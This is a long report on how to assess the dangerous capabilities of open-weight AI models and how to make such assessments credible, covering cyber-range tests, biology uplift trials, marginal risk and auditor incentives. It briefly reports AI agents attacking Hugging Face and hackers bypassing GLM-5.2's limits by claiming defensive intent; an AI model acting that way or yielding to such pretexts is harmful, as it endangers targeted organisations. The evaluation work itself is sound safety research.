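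A prize also gives only a lower bound on what the released parts can do together. Someone with a valuable method may keep it secret, and a small prize won't attract people who could earn more elsewhere. If nobody solves the task, it may be because nobody skilled enough entered.

### Leaving a margin for what the tests missed

If every test gives a lower bound, a government or developer that waits for a score to reach the danger level will sometimes act too late. Davidson and colleagues propose a safety buffer, meaning action at a somewhat lower level. Tse and colleagues recommend the same for open-weight models, partly because a developer can't tighten access after publishing the weights.

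It is hard to decide how large the buffer should be. Tse and colleagues leave it to an overall judgement that accounts for who might use the model, where, and how well society could cope. Even a warning level set at half the dangerous score might leave too small a buffer. Suppose, for illustration, that experts considered a score of 50% on ExploitBench dangerous and set the warning level at 25%. GLM-5.2 scored 24.4%, just below the warning level. Two months later, further training had raised the score to 54.4% in GLM-5.3.

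A wider buffer would have caught it, but would also have caught weaker models that never became dangerous, and their developers would have had good reason to complain. The buffer should reflect how much similar models have improved after release. Measuring that requires retesting old models with new methods, which assessors seldom do because there is always a new model to test.

### Testing again when a new part appears

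An assessment of combined capability needs a date, because each new release can make it an underestimate. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers retest a model whenever they significantly change its training data, later training, design, use of tools or manner of release. They also recommend periodic reviews of whether small increases have added up to a large one.

Their list covers changes that a developer makes to its own model but leaves out changes that other people make, such as a better public harness or another company's model that is strong where the developer's is weak. Either could raise what people can do with a model that hasn't changed in a year, and its developer may not be watching for it. An assessor of combined capability should treat a new harness, a new training method or a large fall in the price of computing as a reason to retest.

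When a new part is released, the assessor can keep the best systems found so far, swap the new part into each and run the same tasks. If there are ten such systems, a new harness requires ten tests instead of the thousands needed to start over. The tasks have to stay the same, or at least overlap, because otherwise a change in the score may come from the different tasks.

This shortcut works badly if the assessor keeps only the systems with the best overall scores. In the two-model example, A finished 18% of the tasks and B finished 24%, so an assessor who kept only B would have missed the combination that finished 72%. It is safer to record results for each stage and keep any model that is the best at one of them, however poor it is at the rest.

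## Judging whether a capability is dangerous

An assessor who knew exactly what people could do with publicly available models and hardware would still not know how much harm to expect. A model that can complete a simulated attack adds to the harm only if someone chooses to use it in a real one, can manage the steps the test left out, and could not have done as much damage without it. The harm also depends on the targets, which may have good defences and may use the same model to improve them.

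### What an assessor needs besides test scores

Different people hold the missing knowledge, and most of them keep part of it secret:

| What the assessor needs to know | Who knows most about it | What they keep secret |
|---|---|---|
| Who might misuse a model, and with what skill | Intelligence services, police, researchers who study terrorism and crime | Current suspects and plots |
| Which steps of a harmful project are hardest | Virologists, weapons scientists, professional hackers | Details that would help someone past those steps |
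| What people can do without the model | Researchers who run trials with a control group | Some results about weapons |
| How good the defences are | Security teams, insurers, public health agencies | Weaknesses nobody has repaired |
| How much defenders gain from the model | Organisations that use it for defence | Incidents they would rather not report |

No one in the middle column could fill in the whole table. UK AISI gets some of what it lacks from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence agency, which it consults when building simulated networks. An assessor without such contacts has to rely on public records. Secrecy also makes the assessment harder to check. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, notes that hiding a test's details may keep dangerous information from spreading but prevents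 outsiders from judging the test's quality.

The hardest steps deserve the most attention because they limit how much help with the other steps can achieve. Suppose a project has three steps, and a person working alone has a 50% chance of completing each of the first two and a 2% chance of completing the third. That person has a 0.5% chance of completing the whole project. A model that made the first two steps certain to succeed would raise this to only 2%. A model that helped only with the third step, raising its chance of success to 50%, would raise the total to 12.5%. A high score on the easy steps can therefore cause alarm even when the model adds little to the chance of completing the project.

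### Describing the attacker

Which step is hardest depends on who is attempting it. Zhang, in what was originally a master's project at Tsinghua University, proposes that assessors describe an imagined attacker by six attributes before they design a test. He gives two examples, which look like this on his scale:

| Attribute | Radicalised graduate researcher | Small criminal group |
|---|---|---|
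| Skill with AI | Runs a model independently | Builds software around models |
| Knowledge of the field | Some specific expertise | Knows the concepts, can follow instructions |
| Organisation | Works alone | Five people with an informal leader |
| Equipment | A shared university laboratory | Its own purpose-built systems |
| Money | Under $1,000 | $50,000 to $1 million |
| Time | One to six months | One day to one week |

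The researcher already knows the biology, so a biology quiz would show little about how much a model could help. Zhang suggests using expert participants to test whether the model can plan a long project. The criminals know less about their target, so for them he would test whether the model speeds up research on it.

The scheme is hard to apply consistently. Zhang describes the researcher as using little more than ordinary consumer chatbots, which is one level below the AI skill level he assigns. He also describes the criminals' equipment as rented, but assigns them the level for people who own theirs. If Zhang can place his own examples inconsistently, two assessors will sometimes disagree. They could at least see where they disagreed, which is impossible when one policy warns of "low-skilled" attackers and another of "terrorists".

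Of the twelve AI developers whose safety policies Zhang surveyed, Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no attacker. Magic, a small American company, gave the most specific description, a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Zhang adds that major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have mostly published nothing of this kind, though they have the least control over who uses their models.

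Past attacks give some idea of realistic budgets. Zhang cites a study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000 in today's money. The September 11 attacks cost about $900,000, and the sarin programme of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo about $69 million. The adversary in OpenAI's study of gpt-oss had a seven-figure computing budget, far more than nearly all the European plots cost but much less than Aum Shinrikyo spent.

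### How far open-weight models get in a cyber attack

Cyber attack is the easiest danger to test, because an assessor can build a target and let a model attack it. In July 2026, UK AISI published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first public study of the question. It tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a weak cipher. UK AISI sorted the tasks by the experience a person would typically need: 18 for a technical person who knew little about security, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner and 8 for an expert with at least ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task.

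GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best models released four months before it. The comparison is least certain at the expert level, where it rests on eight tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The other test was The Last Ones, the simulated 32-step network attack that UK AISI and CAISI also used for Kimi K3. The network has about 20 computers, and UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. It finished about level with Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. UK AISI couldn't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or had lost track of a long plan. If that step was the only obstacle, a second model or a human might have helped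 it continue.

UK AISI concluded from these results that the two models trailed the leaders by four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it had measured through most of 2025. That estimate understates how far DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed on the simulated network, where it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that was not among the leaders at hacking even when it was new.

The low cost of a run makes the results more worrying. At advertised prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Even Zhang's poorest attacker, with less than $1,000, could afford about 20 runs with GLM-5.2. There is also some evidence that criminals are interested in GLM-5.2. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) describes forum posts in which hackers shared ways around the model's limits.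 Some found that they only had to claim they wanted to protect their company. The posts don't show how many real attacks followed.

UK AISI and CAISI then tested Kimi K3 together and published the results on 23 July, four days before the date by which Moonshot had promised to release the weights. They compared it with GLM-5.2 and the leading American models:

| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
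|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Average steps completed on The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports the exact ExploitBench scores. The benchmark gives credit for intermediate steps such as crashing the browser component, but an attacker usually wants the final step, arbitrary code execution (running any program they like on the target). Kimi K3 achieved it on none of the 41 tasks, while the leading American models achieved it on 20. Kimi K3's score of 32.2% therefore overstates how useful it would have been to someone attacking a browser.

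Yet Kimi K3 completed a simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, and UK AISI and CAISI concluded from this that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. This is compatible with the poor exploit results, because the simulated network's builders had planted weaknesses in it, and a poorly maintained company network may have similar ones.

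The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3's exploit scores were weak because of how it was trained. The US science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had accused Moonshot of training it on answers from Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking questions, so such answers would have taught Kimi K3 little about hacking. If this guess is right, the safeguards on hosted models also slow the spread of dangerous skills to open-weight ones. The delay may be short, though, since Z.ai reported a score of 54.4% on ExploitBench for GLM-5.3 three weeks after the assessment.

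### What changes when someone is defending

The Last Ones tests whether a model can find and follow a route through a network, but not whether it could do so unnoticed. The test has no security staff or defensive software, and models aren't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm.

A security team watching for attacks could make a very large difference. Suppose each of the 32 steps had a 5% chance of alerting the team, which then stopped the attack. An attacker who could otherwise complete every step would get to the end about 19% of the time. If the chance were 1% per step, the attacker would succeed 72% of the time. Kimi K3 finished one run in ten with nobody watching, so it would succeed about 2% of the time in the first case and 7% in the second.

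These tests do not reveal the true chance of detection, which varies from one company to another. The Kimi K3 result is good evidence of danger to organisations without working defences, but weak evidence about a bank with a security team on duty all night.

UK AISI has since built a harder target, Zero Energy, which simulates a research company with stronger security and no planted route. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported in December 2026 that the two OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The network had taken five months to build, and GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

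This weakens but does not refute the argument that only careless organisations need to worry. Zero Energy's computers had automatic protection, but no people or AI systems were responding to the attack. UK AISI had also switched off one of Windows' security features because it didn't work well in the simulation, and a mistake in the router's settings gave the models a better starting position than intended. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, cautioned that the test did not prove a model could evade a capable security team.

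Both models are hosted, and UK AISI disabled their safeguards for the test. No company would be monitoring the users of an equally capable open-weight model. If the lag of four to seven months held, an open-weight model would match GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027. But UK AISI warned in July that the lag it measured did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the leading models' recent jumps.

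### What biology and chemistry questions can show

Most tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon consist of questions for the model, because assessors can't safely let people try to make one and count how many succeed. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that models reached its baseline for PhD-level experts on open-ended questions in 2024 and went on to exceed it by up to 60%.

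Scale AI developed a newer test of this kind, DualChem, with CAISSI (formerly CAISI). It has 600 unpublished chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes, such as questions about a process that can make either a useful material or a harmful one. Scale tested about 30 models, which typically answered half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67%, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. When a model identified a question as risky, it usually answered anyway. The researchers had expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

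The failure to refuse matters for a hosted model because the owner can correct it, but accuracy matters more for an open-weight model because users can remove any refusals. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, told FedScoop that the team wanted to study how much help a novice could get, but DualChem measures the quality of the help, and neither figure shows what a novice could do with it.

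Some researchers measure a model's effect directly by giving one group of people the model and another group only the internet. Zhang describes a March 2026 trial in which novices answered biosecurity questions, and those with access to leading models were about four times as accurate as those without. This is closer to the real concern than a test of the model alone, but the participants only had to write answers.

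### A trial with novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, made the comparison in a laboratory. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet but no AI models, while the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks, participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and received no technical instruction.

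The work imitated the production of a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The main measure was whether a participant could complete three tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

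The trial could not rule out that models helped. There were only nine successes in total, so one more or one fewer would change the result. The 95% interval ranges from models cutting the success rate by about three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 19% and 40%, but the tasks were much harder than they or outside forecasters expected. They calculate that if models had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

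Other results suggest a modest benefit. With models, 68.8% of participants grew the cells, compared with 55.3% without, and those with models succeeded about six days sooner. The group with models also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that models made participants 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, though anything from 0.74 to 2.6 times was plausible. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

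The participants' experience helps explain why a model can beat experts at answering questions and still give a beginner little help. Models gave usable instructions for growing cells, but for the assembly task they often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials, which a novice couldn't easily spot. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it. Questions written by experts don't reveal these difficulties because experts already know what to ask.

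Participants in the trial didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, so success outside the trial would have been rarer. But they had only four hours of training in using models, and 40% of the group never showed a model a picture of their work, so more practised users might have gained more.

The age of the models is a more serious limit. Most of the work used models from the first half of 2025, and GPT-5 was available only for about the last two weeks. In CAISI's tests the following April, DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5. Those tests did not cover help with laboratory work, but they make it plausible that anyone can now download a model as good as most of those in the trial. Hosted models have improved since then.

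Question tests and laboratory trials are therefore useful for different decisions. An assessor can test a new model with questions within days. A very poor score is fairly good evidence that the model would be a poor guide, and a high score is a reason to look further. A trial measures the model's effect on people, but it takes months, needs many more participants than anyone is likely to recruit if success is rare, and describes models that are old by the time it is published. Repeating a trial occasionally would show how much practical help usually comes with a given score. Tracking participants through each intermediate step would make each trial more informative.

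### The marginal-risk argument

The group that had only the internet illustrates a wider idea. Marginal risk is the harm a released model adds beyond what people could already do without it. Defenders of open release often rely on it, and their argument has four premises:

1. A release is responsible only for the harm it adds, not for all the harm people do with the model.
2. People who might misuse the model already have alternatives, including search engines, textbooks and earlier models.
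3. The new model adds little to what those alternatives provide.
4. The benefits of releasing it outweigh that small addition.

Counting only the harm a model adds is hard to object to, because withholding the model would protect nobody if an identical one were already on thousands of computers.

Other open-weight models give attackers a real alternative to a newly released one, because nobody supervises their users either. A hosted model is a weaker alternative, because its owner can cut off someone who seems to be planning an attack. An assessor who compares an open-weight model with a hosted one whose safeguards are switched off will therefore underestimate how much the release adds to what attackers could already get.

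Developers have tried to measure how much a new model adds to the danger from existing ones. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) examines CWM, an open-weight coding model from Meta. On a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, CWM scored 78.1%, while three comparable open-weight models scored between 83.2% and 86.4%. CWM also scored lowest in chemistry, though the gap between it and one of the other models was well within the margin of error. The scores support the view that CWM would teach people little about biological weapons that they couldn't learn from an existing model. They don't measure other ways a coding model might help, such as running laboratory software.

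OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss was closer. On a test of practical biology knowledge and troubleshooting, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below o3, OpenAI's leading hosted model, and other open-weight models did about as well. Even so, Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release could add some biological capability. OpenAI released the model because it judged the addition small enough.

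Critics reply that small steps add up. If each of ten releases adds 10% to the best existing capability, all ten pass the test, but the tenth model is 2.6 times as capable as the starting point. Something like this happened on ExploitBench in the summer of 2026. Kimi K3 scored about eight points more than GLM-5.2, and GLM-5.3 scored about 22 more than Kimi K3, a total rise of 30 points in two months. Each release also becomes part of the baseline for the next, so two developers can each defend a release by pointing to what the other has released or is about to release.

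Each side's baseline suits a different decision. A developer considering a single model can't undo earlier releases, so it makes sense to compare the model with what is available today. A government considering a policy for all releases can affect the whole series, so it should compare them with a fixed starting point, such as what people could do with the internet alone. An assessor should report both comparisons. Otherwise a reader may take a small difference from last month's model as evidence that open-weight models in general add little.

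The result also depends on who the attacker is assumed to be. A model may help an undergraduate a great deal but an experienced virologist not at all. If two developers assume different attackers, each is measuring what Zhang calls "a delta against a different zero".

### What defenders gain

The last premise concerns benefits, and the most important benefit of hacking capabilities is defence. The best-documented example is Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 in July 2026, after the safeguards on hosted models had blocked its investigation of the attack by OpenAI's agents. Its staff ran the model on their own computers to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, and none of the stolen passwords and keys in the log left the company's systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that this and other AI tools did in hours what would usually have taken days.

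The case shows that an open-weight model can help a defender in an emergency, but it is less clear that only an open-weight model could have done so. Hosting companies could verify security staff in advance and relax their filters for them. That would have prevented the blocked requests, but the defender would still have had to send secrets to an outsider. Hugging Face recommends keeping a capable model ready on one's own computers, but adds that its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

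One successful investigation also doesn't show that defenders gain more than attackers. Z.ai makes this broader case for GLM-5.3, saying the world needs an "open shield" and offering to scan open-source projects for flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). But finding a flaw protects people only after someone has written a fix and users have installed it, while an attacker can use the flaw at once. Zhang adds that an attacker needs only one way in while a defender has to guard them all, and cites early polling in which experts leaned towards attackers gaining more in the short term.

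An assessor could test whether a model helps attackers more than defenders by having one team use it to attack a network while another uses it to defend the network, then repeating the contest with both teams using an older model. If the attackers won more often with the newer model, its release would probably favour attackers on networks of that kind. Results for well-staffed companies might not apply to a small hospital, which may have nobody to run the model. A rough balance between attackers and defenders in hacking would not imply one in biology, where defenders have nothing that spreads as quickly as a software update.

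### Setting a threshold of concern

A developer or government has to use these assessments to make a decision. Many AI companies make if-then commitments to take a certain measure, such as limiting access to a model or withholding it, if the model reaches a certain level in a test. To set the level, they have to choose a harm and an attacker, work out which capability would let that attacker cause that harm, and then find a test that indicates the capability.

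Magic's policy shows how difficult the final steps are. It specifies an attacker's education, time and money, and treats a model as dangerous if it would give that person a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure. But nobody can test this, and reasonable people could disagree about whether 5% is substantial. Experts can estimate how much a model raises the chance of an attack, but they have no special authority to decide how large a chance the public should accept.

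There are good reasons to set a lower threshold for open-weight models, in addition to the safety buffer that any incomplete test requires. A hosted model's safeguards stop some misuse. If they stopped 90% of it, a hosted model could have capabilities ten times as dangerous as those of an open-weight model without safeguards and do no more damage. The owner can also withdraw a hosted model. Suppose a capability creates a 1% chance of a serious attack each month. The total chance is about 3% if the owner withdraws the model after three months, but about 30% if copies of an open-weight model remain in use for three years.

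That calculation holds the monthly risk constant, which is often too pessimistic. Software companies repair flaws, and an old model adds little risk once people can download a better one. Defences against a new disease usually take longer to prepare than software fixes, so the case for a lower threshold is stronger in biology than in hacking. But a lower threshold also delays models that defenders and researchers could use, and it achieves less if a developer elsewhere releases an equivalent model.

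Tests may also fail to show which side of the threshold a model is on. Zhang recounts that in February 2026, Anthropic admitted it could not confidently rule out that Opus 4.6 would help a moderately resourced state programme develop weapons of mass destruction. Four months later, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on UK AISI's short hacking tasks. Those tasks don't involve biology, but the match is a reason to check whether the same doubt applies to GLM-5.2. Anthropic could release its model with safeguards and monitor its use, but the developer of an open-weight model has to settle the doubt before release or accept it permanently. Whoever sets a threshold should therefore decide in advance what a developer must do when the tests are inconclusive.

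## What makes an assessment credible

A correct judgement about danger achieves little if the people who have to act on it suspect that the assessor is mistaken or lying. The credibility of an assessment is how much it should change the beliefs of a listener who knows the assessor's interests. A confident press release may persuade readers who don't know its author's motives without being credible in this sense. An assessor could also be right every time and still have little credibility if listeners couldn't tell it apart from a careless or corrupt one.

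### How far one report should change a belief

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that a newly released model is dangerous. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would be dangerous and 900 safe. A careful assessor warns about 90% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones. That makes 90 correct warnings and 90 false ones, so a warning from this assessor should raise the listener's estimate to 50%.

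An alarmist assessor, perhaps one that sells protection against AI attacks, warns about 90% of the dangerous models and 60% of the safe ones. Among 100 dangerous models and 900 safe ones, it gives 90 correct warnings and 540 false ones. Its warning should therefore raise the belief that a model is dangerous only from 10% to 14%.

Bayes' rule gives the general relationship:

odds after the report = odds before it × (chance of the report if the model is dangerous ÷ chance of the report if it is safe)

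The starting odds are 1 to 9. The careful assessor's warning multiplies them by 9, and the alarmist's multiplies them by 1.5. False alarms caused by bad equipment weaken a warning as much as those caused by greed, so an assessor needs competence as well as honesty.

Listeners seldom know these rates. If they think a warning is equally likely to have come from the careful assessor or the alarmist, they should expect false alarms for about 35% of safe models, and the warning should raise their belief to only 22%. If the careful assessor had proved that it was careful, its warning could have raised their belief to 50%.

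A finding against the assessor's interest usually counts for more than one in its favour. For example, a developer testing its own models might call about 95% of the safe ones safe and, because it wants to sell them, about 60% of the dangerous ones too. If a listener initially sees a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, the developer's assurance that it is safe should lower that estimate to about 7%, while an admission that it is dangerous should raise it to 47%. The developer hides most of the bad news, so what it does admit probably rests on evidence too strong to dismiss.

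Listeners have to identify an assessor's interests correctly, though. A company that calls its own model dangerously good at hacking is also advertising the model's capabilities, and it may want rules that would burden its competitors.

### Eight ways to earn belief

Assessors and the people who commission them can use several devices to lower the error rates that a sensible listener would assume:

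| Device | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| The assessed company doesn't control payment | Softening a report to keep a client | Someone else has to find the money |
| A third party assigns the assessor | Shopping for a lenient assessor | The choice may fall on someone who doesn't suit the job |
| Methods fixed in advance | Picking the tests that gave the desired answer | Less freedom to pursue surprises |
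| Held-out tests | Training on the questions | Outsiders can't look for mistakes in them |
| Replication by a rival | Invented results and undetected errors | Time and computing for a second set of tests |
| Stated uncertainty | Presenting luck as a finding | A vaguer message, which officials can more easily ignore |
| Publishing failures and corrections | Reporting only the successes | Embarrassment, and material for opponents |
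| Disclosing funding | Hidden motives | Some lost donors and contributors |

The evidence that these devices work is uneven. It is strongest for payment and assignment, and it comes from factories.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

In 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat began requiring its more polluting factories to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. As safeguards, the state recertified audit teams every two years, limited each team to 15 factories a year and barred an audit firm from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

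Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment they ran with the state's pollution regulator. They took all 473 eligible factories in the regions around Gujarat's two largest cities and randomly placed about half of them under a new system with four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
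2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

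Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of the factories met the limit for airborne particles. Most of their readings (73%) were between 75% and 100% of the limit. When the engineers measured the same factories, 59% were over the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of the old system's audit readings falsely showed compliance. The new system made such readings about 80% less likely. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once were more truthful under the new one, so better recruitment doesn't explain the improvement.

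Factories under the new system also cut their average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the research network to which the four economists belong. The reduction came almost entirely from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. The regulator rarely threatened to close a factory that was slightly over a limit, but it usually threatened closure or cut off the utilities when a reading was more than ten times the limit. The worst polluters therefore had the most to lose from an honest audit, which probably explains this pattern. In 2015, Gujarat extended random assignment to the whole state, using software that prevents both the auditors and the regulator from influencing who audits whom.

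Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. The pollution auditors reported did jump when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on one another. An auditor can simply keep the extra pay if nobody checks the readings, and a reputation for leniency remains valuable even with some checks if factories can still choose their auditors.

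### How far the analogy goes

Two competent teams that test the same AI model may get very different scores, whereas two teams that measure emissions from the same chimney with the same instruments should get similar readings. Each score is only a lower bound on what the model can do, so a bonus for agreeing with the checkers could reward assessors even when neither group tried hard. It would be better to pay assessors a bonus for finding performance that others had missed but can reproduce.

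Gujarat also had dozens of audit firms to choose from. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, says that few organisations can test advanced models rigorously and securely. Choosing an assessor by lottery from three or four of them would prevent some shopping around, but it might also assign a biology specialist to test a hacking tool.

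The factories polluted less because the regulator could punish them. Punishing a developer can't recall model weights it has already released, though a developer that expects a truthful report might be more careful before its next release. The experiment also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that the checkers might have begun colluding with the auditors if it had gone on longer.

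In one respect an open-weight model is easier to audit than a factory, because checkers can repeat a test without anyone's permission.

The experiment's most useful lesson for AI may be how badly the original safeguards worked. Gujarat certified its auditors, limited their workload and made rotation compulsory, yet auditors were inventing readings. Anyone who proposes certification to make AI assessors trustworthy should explain why it would work better in AI than it did in Gujarat.

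### Ratings that the seller pays for

Credit rating agencies face a similar conflict. A company or bank that issues bonds usually pays an agency to rate how likely investors are to get their money back. The agency's customer wants a high rating, while the investors who rely on the rating want an accurate one.

Duflo and colleagues cite two studies of this conflict. Griffin and Tang compared two teams within one credit rating agency that judged the same kind of complex loan packages. The internal surveillance team was more accurate than the team that dealt with the business side, and the gap between their judgements predicted which ratings the agency later cut. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Neither study was an experiment,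 so other differences between the teams or agencies may explain part of the results, but both are consistent with the findings from Gujarat.

Reform has been modest. In 2008, New York's attorney general got the agencies to agree to charge for their ratings in advance, so that an issuer couldn't wait to see a rating before deciding whether to pay for it. Congress later restricted the other services they could sell to the companies they rated, but the issuer still chose the agency. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no enacted reform in any auditing market that had fundamentally changed the auditor's incentives.

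Making investors pay would create other problems. They would want the information before anyone else had it, whereas a warning about an AI model is most useful when everyone can read it. An insurer or a security company that paid for an assessment might also prefer an alarming result.

### A public test that companies accept

NIST has avoided most of these conflicts in its tests of face recognition software, which it has run for more than two decades. Developers send NIST a working copy of their program and pay nothing. NIST runs the program on its own computers, using photographs the developers haven't seen, such as visa and police pictures, and publishes the results under the developers' names. It also limits how often each developer can submit a program, which makes it harder to keep trying until one does well by luck.

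The programme has published unwelcome results. Its 2019 study of demographic differences found that many face recognition programs falsely matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. Developers kept submitting programs after the study. Companies advertise good NIST rankings, and critics of the technology cite NIST's error rates in their campaigns. It is good evidence of a source's credibility that people on both sides of a dispute rely on it.

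However, face recognition is unusually easy to test. Two photographs either show the same person or they don't, and the government already owned millions of suitable pictures. Participation was also voluntary, and Amazon, which offered its face recognition as a cloud service, did not take part in the 2019 study. The developer of an open-weight model couldn't prevent it from being tested by declining to take part.

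### Twenty-seven attempts at a leaderboard

A company that can test its models many times in private and publish only the best result can make them look better than they are. Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking run by LMArena, shows visitors two anonymous chatbots' answers to the same question and asks which is better. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that a handful of companies could test several versions of a model there before release and retract scores they didn't like. Meta tested 27 versions before it launched its Llama 4 models.

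The advantage depends on how precise the scores are. Suppose all 27 versions were equally good and each score had a margin of error of 27 points either way, the margin LMArena quotes for one score in the dispute. The highest score would then be about 28 points too high on average. More votes would shrink both the margin and the advantage.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* estimates that a company would gain about 11 points from 50 private tests with 3,000 votes each, and that the gain disappears as people vote on the released model. It also argues that a company that tests many versions and releases the best one gives the public a better product. Both points are reasonable, but new votes correct the score only if the company releases the version that earned it, and they don't show how many other versions did badly.

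LMArena disputes several of the paper's other findings. For example, it says the paper's figure for a boost of more than 100 points comes from a simulation with an arbitrary amount of variation. It also says the paper's count of open models (8.8% of the leaderboard, against LMArena's 40.9%) leaves out open-weight models such as Llama.

The critics also had a stake in the leaderboard. The programmer Simon Willison highlighted the paper's disclosure that some of its authors had submitted their own models to the leaderboard, including several from the company Cohere, and that this experience had prompted the study. LMArena replied that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in early 2025, more than it had for some larger companies. The disclosure is a reason to look harder at the claims that depend on the critics' choices of method, but it doesn't weaken the evidence about Meta, since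 LMArena didn't deny the private tests.

After the paper appeared, LMArena announced that it would state explicitly that every developer may test several versions, and that it would mark which models it had retired. If a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, LMArena would label the score "provisional" until the released model had collected 2,000 new votes. This would help readers discount an inflated score, but listing every private attempt would help them more. Medical researchers address the same problem by registering trials before starting them, so that others can see which results were never published.

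Fixing the methods in advance also stops assessors from misleading themselves. If an assessor runs 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of showing a difference that isn't there, the chance of at least one false finding is 64%. CAISI guarded against this by committing to its benchmark suite before testing DeepSeek V4 Pro. Assessors can still investigate surprising results if they say which analyses they added later.

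### Who owned the mathematics questions

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, in November 2024. OpenAI had paid for it, but under their contract Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to say so, which it received only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model and a record score on the benchmark. Epoch explained only later, in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, that OpenAI owned the problems. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and had access to the questions and solutions, except for a set of 50, still unfinished, whose solutions Epoch would withhold.

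The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that most of the mathematicians who wrote the FrontierMath problems had believed only Epoch would use them. In the online discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the material, and one reader advised putting that agreement in writing.

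There is no public proof that OpenAI broke the agreement, but outsiders couldn't rule it out. They should therefore have given o3's record score less weight than the same score on questions that OpenAI had never seen. They didn't know to do this because Epoch hadn't told them who owned the test.

Epoch promised to tell future contributors about funding and access before they took part. Its page for the revised benchmark, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, now states that OpenAI paid for the work and has exclusive access to part of it. Our World in Data repeats this notice beside its chart of the results, where readers who never visit Epoch's site can see it.

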